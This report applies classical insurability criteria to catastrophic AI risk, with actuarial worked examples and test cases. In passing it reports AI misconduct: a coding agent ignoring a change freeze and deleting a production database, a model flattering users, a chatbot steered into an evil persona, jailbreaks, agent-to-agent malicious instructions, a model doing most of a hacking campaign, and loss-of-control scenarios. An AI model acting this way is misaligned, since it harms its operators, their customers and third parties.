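# Can catastrophic AI risk be insured? Applying the classical insurability criteria

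## What insurers mean by an insurable risk

In insurance, many people or firms each pay a modest, certain premium to a company that promises to pay for a large, uncertain loss if one of them suffers it. A risk is insurable when private insurers can cover it at a price that buyers will pay and that keeps the insurer solvent. Insurers and economists have drawn up lists of conditions for insurability, and since the 1980s researchers have applied them to AIDS, terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and climate change. They now apply them to artificial intelligence because businesses want the cover. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports that more than 90% of the 600 corporate insurance decision-makers surveyed see a need for insurance against losses from generative AI.

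### How pooling makes losses predictable

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses. Each has a 1% chance of burning down in any year, and a fire costs $200,000. An uninsured owner's expected loss (the average over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is 1% × $200,000 = $2,000 a year. But the actual loss is either nothing or $200,000, and its standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results stray from their average, is about $19,900.

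The insurer's losses are much more predictable. With n houses and a yearly chance of fire p, it expects np = 100 fires and $20 million of claims a year. If the fires are independent, the standard deviation of their number is √(np(1−p)) = √99, or about 10 fires, which comes to $2 million. A premium of $2,000 a house therefore covers the claims in an average year. Adding a modest margin, for a premium of $2,600, covers 130 fires, and a year worse than that comes about once in 600. The insurer also has to charge enough to pay its staff and rent.

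This is pooling, which the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The Actuarial Meaning of Insurance* (2022) defines as spreading the losses of the few over the whole group. The paper attributes the reduction in risk to the law of large numbers, by which an insurer's actual results come closer to the expected ones as it takes on more exposures. In the house example, with n houses that each have a probability p of fire, the standard deviation as a share of expected fires is √((1−p)/(np)). That is about 100% for 100 houses, 10% for 10,000 and 1% for a million. The standard deviation in the number of fires grows with the pool, reaching about 100 for the million houses, but premium income grows faster. The economist Richard Zeckhauser, quoted in EBSCO's *Actuarial Statistics*, gives a similar example in which 100,000 people each face a 1% risk of loss. The chance that 1,100 or more of them have losses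 is only one in 1,000.

An insurer takes over other people's uncertainties and has to build stability out of them. Baruch Berliner, who worked at the Swiss Reinsurance Company and whose criteria come up below, called this "the insurance company's paradox" in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* (1984). The law of large numbers resolves the paradox if the risks are sufficiently independent.

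That proviso would fail if all 10,000 houses stood in one dry valley, with a 1% chance each year of a wildfire that burned them all. Each owner's risk would be unchanged, and expected claims would still be $20 million a year. But the insurer would have, on average, 99 years without a claim for every year in which it owed $2 billion. At $2,600 a house, it would collect $26 million a year, so it would need about 77 fire-free years to save enough to cover the fire.

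### Limits, layers, reinsurance and capital

Insurers have several ways to keep a loss to a size they can pay. The policy limit is the most an insurer will pay under a policy. A deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder bears before the insurer pays anything. Between the two, several insurers can share one large risk by cutting it into layers. An insurer that takes the layer from A to B pays nothing on a loss L below A, pays the excess over A when L falls inside the layer, and pays the full width of the layer when L is larger still:

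payment = min( max(L − A, 0), B − A )

Suppose an office tower worth $500 million suffers $120 million of damage. The insurer covering the layer from zero to $50 million pays $50 million, the one covering the layer from $50 million to $200 million pays $70 million, and the one covering the layer above $200 million pays nothing. Higher layers pay out less often, so each dollar of cover in them has a smaller expected loss.

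Reinsurance is insurance for insurance companies. The valley's insurer could keep a small part of the wildfire risk and pay reinsurers to carry the rest. For a reinsurer that also covers storms in Florida and earthquakes in Japan, the valley is one risk among many unrelated ones, so pooling works again. That is why, as Berliner noted, reinsurers spread their business across national borders. He also thought a risk could be passed on only so many times, because the number of companies able to carry risk is limited and the cost of passing it on again eventually exceeds the benefit.

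The insurer pays the remaining losses from its capital, the money its owners put up to cover claims when premiums fall short. If it charges $2,000 a house and the houses are scattered, $6 million of capital is enough for a year of 130 fires, but if they are all in the valley, it needs nearly $2 billion. Investors could earn a return on that money elsewhere, so the premium has to include a return for keeping it available.

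*Insurability in Microinsurance Markets* (Biener and Eling, 2012) distinguishes two safety margins that a premium includes in addition to expected losses and expenses. One covers process risk, the ordinary fluctuation of claims around their average, and the other covers parameter risk, the possibility that the insurer has estimated that average incorrectly. Pooling reduces only process risk. If the true chance of fire is 2% and the insurer believes it is 1%, it will collect $26 million in premiums and pay about $40 million in claims, and selling more policies at that price will increase the loss.

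### Two lists of conditions

Berliner's *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982) contains the best-known list of insurability criteria. Later writers sort its nine criteria into actuarial, market and societal groups. American students usually learn a shorter list, such as the six requirements in the textbook *Risk Management for Enterprises and Individuals*, under *Ideal Requisites for Insurability*: many similar exposure units, accidental losses, little possibility of catastrophe, definite losses, a probability distribution that the insurer can determine, and a cost that makes economic sense. The two lists overlap heavily, but each includes criteria that the other lacks. The wording of Berliner's criteria here roughly follows Biener and Eling.

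| Group | Berliner's criterion | Requirement | Nearest textbook condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Randomness of loss occurrence | Losses independent and predictable | Accidental losses; determinable probabilities |
| Actuarial | Maximum possible loss | Manageable for the insurer | Little possibility of catastrophe |
| Actuarial | Average loss per event | Moderate | None of its own |
| Actuarial | Loss exposure | Large | Many similar exposure units |
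| Actuarial | Information asymmetry | Moral hazard and adverse selection not excessive | None of its own; overlaps with accidental losses |
| Market | Insurance premium | Covers the insurer's costs; affordable | Economic feasibility |
| Market | Cover limits | Acceptable | None of its own |
| Societal | Public policy | Consistent with societal values | None |
| Societal | Legal restrictions | The law allows the cover | None |
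| – | None of its own | – | Definite losses |

Sources differ on the number of criteria. The Geneva Association (2023), a research body whose members are insurance company chief executives, lists nine. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, attribute eight to Berliner, with no separate item for legal restrictions, and condense them to six. They combine average loss and loss exposure into a requirement that insurers can assess probability and severity, and they include cover limits in the bounded maximum loss. They treat public policy mainly as a matter of intentional acts and moral hazard, and make independence a separate criterion.

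Biener and Eling also changed Berliner's fourth criterion, which was that losses should be frequent. They explain in a footnote that they required a large pool of policyholders instead, because frequent claims cost so much to handle that the premium can exceed the benefit. Hammond and Shapiro (1986), in *AIDS and the Limits of Insurability*, stayed closer to Berliner and judged small, frequent losses more insurable because they are more predictable. I think these views conflict less than they seem to, because an insurer wants many claims across all its policies, so that it can learn the claim rate, but few from any one policyholder.

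### What goes wrong when a condition fails

When losses are not independent, many claims arrive together. One event can hit many policyholders, as Hurricane Andrew did around Miami in 1992, or one loss can make the next more likely, as when fire spreads from one house to the next. Many early American fire insurers sold policies close to their head offices. This worked in New York until the fire of 1835, after which several insurers could not pay all their claims and went bankrupt, according to *Ideal Requisites for Insurability*.

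A single very large loss can have the same effect as many small ones. The World Trade Center concentrated enormous value in one place. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers honoured their policies on it, then excluded terrorism from new policies until the federal government provided a backstop in 2002.

An insurer cannot sensibly cover only a dozen cars, because with so small a pool it would be gambling. Specialist insurers do cover one-off risks, and Lloyd's of London is known for having insured Bruce Springsteen's voice, but they cannot rely on the law of large numbers within that line of business.

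If nobody can estimate the probability of loss, the insurer does not know what to charge. Past data help only while the future resembles the past, so peacetime death rates are a poor guide to deaths in a war. Past data are also a poor guide when technology changes, even if the change makes things safer. When foam blanketing was a new way to fight fires, actuaries had little information on which to base lower rates and had to rely on engineering data and their own judgment.

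An insurable loss should be accidental, because a policyholder who controls the event can change the probability on which the premium is based. Arson is an extreme example. More commonly, policyholders take less care because someone else bears the loss, which is known as moral hazard. Hammond and Shapiro concede that real risks seldom meet the accidental-loss condition perfectly.

Adverse selection can ruin an insurer even if every policyholder is careful. Suppose that half of the 10,000 scattered houses have a 0.5% chance of fire and the other half have a 1.5% chance. The average is still 1%, so $2,000 still covers expected claims. But the owners of the safer houses have an expected loss of only $1,000. If they know this and the insurer cannot tell the houses apart, many of them may decide that $2,000 is a bad deal and leave. If all of them leave, the insurer collects $10 million from the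 other 5,000 owners and expects to pay them $15 million. Raising the price to $3,000 would cover the expected claims but leave half the houses uninsured.

Indefinite losses lead to disputes over whether the policy applies. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Mississippi's attorney general sued insurers, claiming that homeowner's policies should cover flood damage, and a good deal of money depended on whether wind or water had wrecked a house. Indefinite losses also spoil the data insurers need to set the next year's premiums.

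The market conditions fail when the price is too high for the cover. If a driver can cut a deductible from $500 to $200 by paying $85 more, the extra protection is at most $300 per accident, and the driver may reasonably decline it. Low limits can also make a policy pointless. Biener and Eling found that in health insurance for poor households in developing countries, uncertain data lead to higher premium loadings and lower cover limits, which makes the policies expensive and of doubtful value.

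Law and public policy can block cover that insurers could otherwise sell, such as cover that would reward a crime. They can also restrict the information insurers may use. By 1986, California and Wisconsin had prohibited insurers from using the antibody test for the AIDS virus in underwriting, and Hammond and Shapiro expected insurers to turn to proxy variables instead.

### A matter of degree and price

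Hardly any real risk meets every condition. *Ideal Requisites for Insurability* says that its list describes the ideal risk, and that private insurers cover many risks that meet some of the requirements only partially or not at all. In its examples, flood is uninsurable because so many houses in one place are damaged at once, yet private insurers cover hurricanes, which have much the same problem, and buy reinsurance to limit their losses.

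The Geneva Association calls a risk "perfectly insurable" only if it meets all nine criteria, and grades other risks on each criterion as unproblematic, potentially problematic or highly problematic. Common cyber risks, such as data breaches and ransomware, get the worst grade on randomness and independence, which pooling depends on. Insurers still sell cyber cover, so a bad grade on one criterion, even a central one, is weak evidence that no market can exist. The grades also depend on who gives them. Jia and colleagues, who used a similar three-step scale for generative AI, call such an evaluation "inherently subjective and open to interpretation".

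This leeway has a theoretical basis. In Berliner's account, an insurer becomes more stable whenever a new risk lowers the standard deviation of its results relative to its net premium income, even if that risk is neither identical to the old ones nor independent of them. A somewhat correlated risk can therefore be worth taking if buyers will pay a high enough premium. The Society of Actuaries' *What is (re)Insurable?* suggests that supply and demand may be the most important place to start. The owner of a $200,000 house may gladly pay $2,600 a year to insure against an expected fire loss of $2,000, because a fire would ruin him, but at $20,000 a year he would probably go without insurance.

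Insurers can adjust the amount of cover as well as its price. Hammond and Shapiro describe some combination of higher premiums and reduced cover as the common alternative to refusing a risk, and cite earthquake and war-risk insurance as examples of high rates and limited amounts. In the valley, an insurer with $100 million of capital and no reinsurance cannot promise $200,000 to each of 10,000 owners. It could promise $200,000 to 500 of them or $10,000 to all of them, and in either case the worst possible fire would cost it $100 million. Owners with $10,000 policies would still bear 95% of a $200,000 loss themselves.

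## Defining the AI loss to be tested

In the house examples, the event was a fire, the policyholder was the owner, the loss was damage to the owner's own property, and the policy paid up to $200,000. Grading "AI risk" against Berliner's criteria requires specifying the same four things, because the phrase covers everything from a chatbot that invents a refund policy to an engineered pandemic.

### The event

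In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Osborne sorts insurable AI events by cause: capability failures, in which a system performs worse than it should; alignment failures, in which it pursues the wrong goal; and misuse by malicious people. The catastrophic events that matter most to insurers are the failure of a shared model, an AI-enabled cyberattack, an AI-assisted biological attack and loss of control.

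A shared model is usually a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model on which companies build many other products. When its provider changes it, all those products can change at once. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. The update did no catastrophic damage, so the best guides to the size of a catastrophic loss come from outages in ordinary computing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by AI researchers, insurers and brokers, cites estimates that the 2024 CrowdStrike software outage cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. An outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 cost between $5 billion and $15 billion, according to *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*,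 published by Insurance Business.

In a cyberattack or a biological attack, the AI model may work as designed, and the harm comes from the person using it. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude for espionage against dozens of targets, and that Claude had carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations without human intervention. A biological attack could cost far more. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that direct health-related losses from COVID-19 exceeded $10 trillion in the United States alone.

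Loss of control means that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Trout and colleagues also worry about a more diffuse disaster, in which agents (AI systems that plan and act with little supervision) belonging to many companies react to one another's errors, much as trading algorithms have caused flash crashes. An insurer would face many claims at once, as it would if a shared model failed, but there might be no single company to blame.

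The event should be specified because losses of the same size can get different grades on several of Berliner's criteria. A faulty update and a terrorist attack might each cost $20 billion, but the update is an accident that mostly costs businesses revenue, while the attack is a crime that kills people. However, the cause of a loss is seldom clear when a claim is made. Leung and colleagues point out that the same AI loss can look like a cyber incident, a professional error or a crime, depending on whether AI was the cause of the loss, the tool, the product that failed or merely part of the background. For instance, a legal citation that a model made up looks like professional negligence, and a faked video of an executive looks like fraud. Their catalogue of 55 AI threats is also a poor guide to the size of losses, since only one threat is in its category for systemic losses.

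### The policyholder and the kind of loss

Insurers could cover either frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, or deployers, which use those models in their own products or operations. The argument for covering developers is that they control the design. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites research finding that developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, and that operators can do less to prevent it as models become more autonomous. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so insurers would have few policyholders among whom to spread the risk.

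There are enough deployers for pooling to work, at least until a model they share fails. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, has said that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's misfiring agent, but not a thousand losses at once from an upstream failure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*. A thousand losses of $500,000 each would also total $500 million, but they are harder to insure because the insurer has sold the policies as if the risks were separate and may not know how large the total could become.

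The policy must also specify whose loss it covers. First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, and liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to others. When Replit's coding agent ignored an instruction to freeze all changes and deleted a production database, the database's owner suffered a first-party loss. Air Canada had a liability loss when its chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline had to honour. A deployer that loses revenue because its model provider is offline also has a first-party loss, although the fault lies with another company. Contingent business interruption insurance covers this kind of loss.

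First-party cover is simpler, because nobody has to prove in court who was at fault. But most victims of a large AI disaster would probably be outsiders with no connection to the developer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces give companies less reason to prevent accidents that harm outsiders than to prevent accidents with their products. Liability cover provides money to pay outsiders' claims, provided that the law gives them a claim. It doesn't cover diffuse harm to society, however large, because nobody can sue for it.

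### The amount

"Catastrophic" can refer to losses of very different sizes. Insurers use the word for rare events that cost roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, a catastrophe is on the scale of a million deaths. An earlier forecasting study put it at 800 million deaths and reported lower probabilities. An insurer could not use either set of probabilities as the chance of a $1 billion claim, because both are for much larger losses.

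Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and virtually none above it. They call risks above that threshold societal-scale, and give AI-enabled bioterrorism and loss of control as examples. They write that catastrophes in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, which leaves it unclear whether insurers could absorb losses between that level and $50 billion.

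The line is a rule of thumb, as the report states. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, so the report is unlikely to understate what insurers can cover. That gives some weight to its pessimism about losses above $50 billion.

Whether an event crosses the $50 billion threshold also depends on which losses one counts. Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, three times the threshold. They attribute $42 billion of that to destroyed property and $14 billion to loss of life. These direct losses total $56 billion, just above the threshold, while property losses alone fall below it. The rest of the $150 billion was lost economic output, which few of the people affected could have claimed from an insurer. In this report, "societal-scale loss" therefore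 means direct losses above $50 billion.

### Why the wording decides the result

A legislator or an insurer then has to put the four choices into words a court can apply. Trout made an early attempt in 2024 with the "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes "or easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. A law might identify such an event by a monetary threshold, a particular technical failure, a type of threat such as a biological weapon, or the people and objects affected, such as critical infrastructure. The developer alone would be liable for these events, up to a fixed cap and whether or not it had been careless, and it would have to carry insurance.

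This proposal suits an insurer because it names the policyholder, makes the loss one of liability and limits the amount. Only the event remains unsettled, and that is the hard part. A court can apply a monetary threshold only after the victims have added up their losses, which may take years. The phrase "easily could have" also covers near misses, where the insurer may have little or no loss to pay and the parties can dispute what would have happened. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) anticipates similar disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident".

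Trout suggested that raising the cap far above, say, $200 billion would lead developers to do less business rather than take more care. He wasn't proposing that figure as the cap, but a cap near it would be well beyond what private insurers are likely to cover.

Insurers already have a definition of generative AI, which they use to exclude it from coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American policies, defines it as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. Trout and colleagues consider this workable for exclusions but would want a finer distinction in policies that cover AI, because the definition includes both a program that draws pictures on request and an agent that makes plans and moves money.

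Parties to an insurance claim may agree that an AI loss has occurred but disagree about how many events it involved. After the attacks on the Twin Towers, billions of dollars depended on whether there had been one event or two. An AI claim could depend on the same question. Suppose a policy covers a developer's liability between $1 billion and $10 billion for each event. Errors from one bad dataset harm 40 companies, and each wins $200 million in court, for a total of $8 billion. The insurer pays $7 billion if a court treats this as one event, but nothing if it finds 40 events, because none of them reaches $1 billion.

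Anthropic's copyright settlement raises the more basic question of whether a loss belongs in the category at all. In July 2026 a federal court gave final approval to the $1.5 billion settlement of a class action over pirated books the company had used to train Claude, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). That is about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several appeals have followed.

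This is a billion-dollar AI loss by policyholder, kind of loss and amount. A frontier developer owes $1.5 billion to other people, and an insurer covering the layer above $1 billion would pay $500 million if its policy included copyright claims. But the loss arose from how Anthropic had obtained its copies of books, not from a model malfunctioning or being misused. An earlier ruling in the case had allowed AI companies to train on books they had bought legally. A company that had pirated the same books for some other purpose might have faced much the same claim.

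In this report, an AI catastrophe means harm of $1 billion or more from one AI-related cause, excluding copyright claims over training data. This leaves out the settlement, although the bill arose from building an AI model and went to an AI developer, and real liabilities of this size are useful to an insurer with little data. An insurer could learn almost nothing from the settlement about how often models fail or help attackers, and including it would make AI catastrophes look more common and easier to measure than they are.

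### Three test cases

The four choices allow far too many combinations to test them all. Three are enough to show how much the answer varies:

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Any AI catastrophe for which the developer is liable | Any AI failure or attack that hits deployers, above all failure of a shared model | Any AI catastrophe with direct losses above $50 billion |
| Policyholder | One frontier developer | 10,000 deployers with the same insurer, many of them using one model | Anyone who suffers the loss or is liable for it |
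| Kind of loss | Liability to others | Own losses and liability to others | Own losses and liability to others |
| Amount covered | The part between $1 billion and $10 billion | Up to the limit of each policy | All of it, without a limit |

Case A is the kind of cover that a law like Trout's might require, in an amount that private insurers could conceivably provide. It pays for the part of a loss between $1 billion and $10 billion, and the developer or other insurers must pay the first $1 billion. Case B is closest to the business that insurers already do. It has to be judged across the insurer's whole book of policies, because a single fault could cost a thousand deployers $1 million each, which would be a catastrophe for the insurer but not for any one policyholder. Case C is roughly what people outside insurance mean when they ask whether an AI catastrophe could be insured.

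Suppose a faulty update to a widely used model causes $60 billion of direct losses. In Case A, the insurer pays its full $9 billion layer if the developer is liable for at least $10 billion, but pays nothing if the developer's contracts leave the losses with its customers. In Case B, the insurer pays $5 billion if 5,000 of the deployers it insures use the model and each has a valid claim for $1 million. In Case C, the insurer pays the whole $60 billion. If the event were instead a pandemic with $10 trillion of direct losses, the Case A insurer would still owe at most $9 billion, while the Case C insurer would owe $10 trillion.

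Human extinction is outside even Case C, because nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim. Trout's companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes that government instead charge developers fees based on the risk and spend the money on research into reducing it. Smaller disasters with the same causes do belong in the test. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and did $5 billion of damage before someone stopped it, there would still be victims to compensate and an insurer to pay them.

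## Checking whether losses would be independent

The insurer in Case B covers 10,000 deployers, the same number of policies as the house insurer had. Whether pooling works as well for it depends on how much the deployers' losses move together. The usual measure is the correlation (ρ), which is 0 when two losses are unrelated and 1 when they always rise and fall together.

Suppose each policy's yearly loss has standard deviation σ, and every pair of policies has the same correlation. The average loss over n policies then has this variance (the square of its standard deviation):

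Var(average loss) = σ² × [ (1 − ρ)/n + ρ ]

This follows from adding the variances of the n policies (σ² each) to the covariances of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs (ρσ² each) and dividing by n². The term (1 − ρ)/n comes from risk specific to each policyholder, and it shrinks as the insurer sells more policies. The term ρ comes from risk the policyholders share and does not depend on n, so selling more policies does not reduce it.

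With a correlation of only 0.01 in Case B, the bracket is 0.99/10,000 + 0.01, or about 0.0101, compared with 0.0001 if the losses were independent. The variance is about 100 times as large and the standard deviation about ten times. Since 1/0.0101 is about 99, the book is no safer than one with 99 independent policies, and selling to a million deployers would raise that number only to about 100.

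Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. The insurer expects $100 million of claims a year. The standard deviation is about $10 million if the losses are independent, and about $100 million if the correlation between any two deployers' losses is 0.01.

### What a correlation of 0.01 looks like

A correlation this small can come from one rare event. Suppose that once a century, on average, a faulty model update causes claims from an extra 1,000 of the 10,000 deployers. In the other 99 years there are about 90 claims, costing $90 million. In the bad year there are about 1,090, costing $1.09 billion. Each deployer's average risk is still 1% a year, and the correlation between any two of them is exactly 0.01. If the fault caused claims from an extra 5,000 deployers, and ordinary years had 50 claims, the correlation would be 0.25 and the book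 would spread risk no better than four independent policies.

The same correlation can also be fairly harmless. If the claim rate were zero in half of all years and 2% in the other half, ρ would again be about 0.01, but a bad year would cost around $200 million. So the insurer needs to know both the correlation and whether it is concentrated in the worst years.

*The Unholy Trinity* (Kousky and Cooke, 2009) treats micro-correlations and tail dependence as separate dangers. Micro-correlations are correlations too small to notice, such as the one El Niño creates between fires in Australia and floods in California. Losses have tail dependence when they are more likely to be extreme together. It is measured as the probability that one loss exceeds a given percentile if the other does, as that percentile approaches 100.

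Claims on the US National Flood Insurance Program from 1980 to 2006 show the effect of micro-correlations. Between randomly chosen pairs of counties, the average correlation in claims was 0.04, and 91% of the correlations were too small to distinguish from zero. The average correlation between the total claims of 100 random counties and those of 100 others was 0.23, and with groups of 500 counties it reached 0.71.

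The reason is that adding up policies averages away the individual luck and leaves the common part. If every policy has the same variance and every pair the same correlation, two separate groups of N policies have a correlation of

Nρ / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Kousky and Cooke think a formula of this kind "should be on the first page of every insurance text book". In Case B, the correlation between losses undermines reinsurance as well as pooling. If two insurers each cover 5,000 deployers, and the losses of any two deployers have a correlation of 0.01, the insurers' total losses have a correlation of 0.98. A reinsurer that accepted both portfolios as separate risks would in effect hold one risk of twice the size.

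Insurers will not have enough claims data in time to tell whether AI losses are independent. With 27 years of flood claims, a correlation between two counties had to exceed about 0.37 to be distinguishable from chance. Armilla and AIUC, two specialists in AI cover, have been selling it for less than two policy years, according to Leung and colleagues.

Tail dependence is even harder to spot, because it doesn't show up in ordinary years. In Florida, wind and flood damage are often unrelated, since a river can rise without a gale, but a severe hurricane causes both. When Kousky and Cooke plotted monthly wind and flood payments by county for 2002–2006, the largest payments of each kind tended to occur together. *Micro Correlations and Tail Dependence* (Cooke, Kousky and Joe, 2010) reports that adding up flood claims seems to strengthen tail dependence too.

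Both problems raise the price of cover. In Kousky and Cooke's example, 10,000 homeowners each face a 1% chance of losing $10,000, so the expected loss is $100 a policy. To keep its chance of insolvency at 0.5%, the insurer must charge about $126 a policy if the losses are independent and $911 if they have a correlation of 0.1. A homeowner with $20,000 in wealth would pay at most about $200. The example exaggerates the price because policyholders provide all the money in one year's premiums. Investors could provide most of it in exchange for a yearly return, but the insurer would still have to raise it.

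### Looking for common causes in Case B

Nobody can yet measure ρ for a book of AI policies, so an insurer has to look for things that could make many policyholders claim in the same year, most obviously a shared foundation model. Trout and colleagues, citing the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, write that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers.

The original figure approximates dollars spent on models, not numbers of deployments, according to a footnote in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). The report puts Anthropic's share at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%, or 88% in total. Menlo Ventures asked about 500 American decision-makers how they divided their work among models, weighted the answers by the size of each business, and compared the results with published accounts. By that measure, one bank spending $50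 million counts as much as 1,000 small firms spending $50,000 each, although to an insurer they are 1,001 policies. Menlo Ventures is also a major investor in Anthropic, according to Dataconomy.

Other data give a different ranking and a different trend in market concentration. Langfuse (2025), which makes software for monitoring AI applications, found that OpenAI had 55.3% of the usage on its platform in September 2025, Google 13.1% and Anthropic 7.3%. Their combined share was about 76%, down from 90% a year earlier. Menlo Ventures' estimates, by contrast, show the three companies' combined share rising after its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) put it at 77%.

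The chance that two randomly chosen deployers have the same provider is more useful for judging independence. If each deployer uses one provider, and the reported shares are roughly shares of deployers, this chance is the sum of the squared shares. The two sources give similar estimates, about 28% on Menlo's December figures and 33% on Langfuse's. If only deployers with the same provider had correlated losses, a correlation of about 0.03 between them would produce the average correlation of 0.01 in the example.

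Two deployers with the same provider will not necessarily fail together. Trout and colleagues point out that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup should help a lot in an outage. It helps much less when a model keeps running but gives wrong answers, because the deployer has no signal to switch.

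Leung and colleagues go further, concluding that independence "fails sharply" for shared models because every firm using the failed model would face the conditions for a claim at the same time. I think this is overstated, since one of their own examples is a fault that makes a model invent answers to a particular class of prompts, which would mainly hurt deployers who send such prompts. But the example also weakens their more reassuring judgment that hallucination (a model's invention of false information) is independent from one deployment to the next, because a single update that introduced the fault could cause thousands of hallucination claims across otherwise unrelated deployments.

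An insurer would therefore like to know which of the deployers it covers would be hit by a given fault. For a hurricane, it can draw a map and relate damage to wind speed. Leung and colleagues note that model failures have no obvious measure of severity comparable to wind speed. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, add that an external scan can establish that a company uses Claude, but not easily for what purpose. Questionnaires go out of date quickly, so they expect insurers to need regular access to the company's internal information.

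### Causes that cross model providers

An insurer could cover equal numbers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google customers. This would reduce the damage from a fault at any one provider, but the customers would still share several other causes of loss.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on, according to Trout and colleagues. A regional cloud failure could stop agents built on several models. It would also produce claims from businesses that do not use AI, so an insurer that already sells cyber cover may have much of this exposure before it sells any AI policies.

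Agent software is another shared layer. Researchers found a flaw that affected all agents on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have leaked customer data. Other weaknesses are common to nearly all models or agents, including jailbreaks that defeat many models' safeguards, malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent, and flaws in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. So far, researchers have found most of the documented flaws before anyone exploited them at scale, and attacks on the near-universal weaknesses have remained demonstrations. Trout and colleagues also credit the industry's speed, because developers rebuild much of the software every few months and old flaws have less time to build up.

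The chain reactions among agents mentioned earlier can happen without a shared supplier. In early 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing Chat into playing an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then picked up those posts as context for later conversations, which made the character easier to bring out. The incident caused no large losses, but an insurer cannot estimate this kind of risk from a list of each company's suppliers.

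One court ruling may be enough to link losses across liability policies. If an appeal court decides that deployers are responsible for what their agents promise customers, claims that looked weak under thousands of policies become strong at the same time. Trout and colleagues say that unexpected shifts in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. Technical backups don't protect against this risk, but covering deployers in several countries should help.

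Governments can also force a model's withdrawal. Laux and colleagues report that Anthropic's Fable 5 model was on sale for three days in June 2026 before the US government forced its withdrawal, and that it returned on July 1 with new safeguards. Few businesses could have come to depend on it in three days, but a similar order against a model in use for a year could interrupt all its users at once.

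RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings to identify five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across different types of insurance, such as cyber and product liability. An insurer that watched only its cyber policies could therefore miss much of its total loss from AI.

Laux and colleagues reach a similar view by sorting AI events into six families: legal exposure from a model's design or training, bad output, bad automated decisions, physical harm, attacks that exploit people or machines, and failures in the AI supply chain. They consider supply-chain failures among the most systemic, since one could affect every user of a model. Attacks vary more, from a faked video call, usually aimed at one company, to a self-spreading program that could reach thousands. Laux and colleagues work for CyberCube,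 which sells risk analytics to insurers and so profits if insurers decide they need better models of accumulation. Their families are a sensible checklist, but an insurer can't use them to estimate how likely any of these events is.

### What the CrowdStrike outage measured

The best-measured example of a shared failure in ordinary software is from July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software disabled computers at businesses around the world. Trout and colleagues cite a study that estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The estimates in the tens of billions mentioned earlier are for the whole United States.

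Averaged over 500 companies, $5.4 billion is about $11 million each, which an insurer could easily pay for one of them. An insurer that covered all 500 in full, and assumed that each had an independent 1% chance of such a loss each year, would have expected five claims a year, costing $54 million in total. The outage would have cost it 100 years of expected claims at once.

No real insurer was in that position, and the CrowdStrike figures are for economic losses, not insured ones. Insurers pay less than the full economic loss because of deductibles, policy limits and gaps in cover. In Case B, for example, the insurer paid $5 billion of a $60 billion loss. Any estimate of insurers' claims based on the CrowdStrike figures has to adjust for this difference.

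Leung and colleagues argue that shared models are the main obstacle to insurability. They say that a provider's failure would count against this view if it caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market. CrowdStrike wasn't an AI provider, but its outage was that kind of failure, and insurers still sell cyber cover two years later. This suggests that insurers can survive losses that aren't independent if their policies limit what they owe. AI policies do this mainly with low limits and with exclusions or sub-limits for shared-provider events.

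AI losses may be worse than this comparison suggests. When the computers stopped, everyone noticed at once and soon learned why. A model might give subtly wrong medical or financial advice for months before anyone noticed, and most of the victims could be the deployers' customers, who would have liability claims to bring.

### Case A: a handful of developers

In Case A, the problem is instead that there are too few frontier developers to form a pool, even if their failures are unrelated. Suppose there are five, and each has an independent 1% chance a year of owing enough to use up the $9 billion layer. An insurer covering all five expects to pay $450 million a year. In about 95% of years it pays nothing, and in most of the others it pays $9 billion, or 20 years of expected claims. The standard deviation of its annual claims is $2 billion, more than four times the expected loss. The insurer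 would need 9,900 such developers to bring that down to 10% of the expected loss, as the house insurer did.

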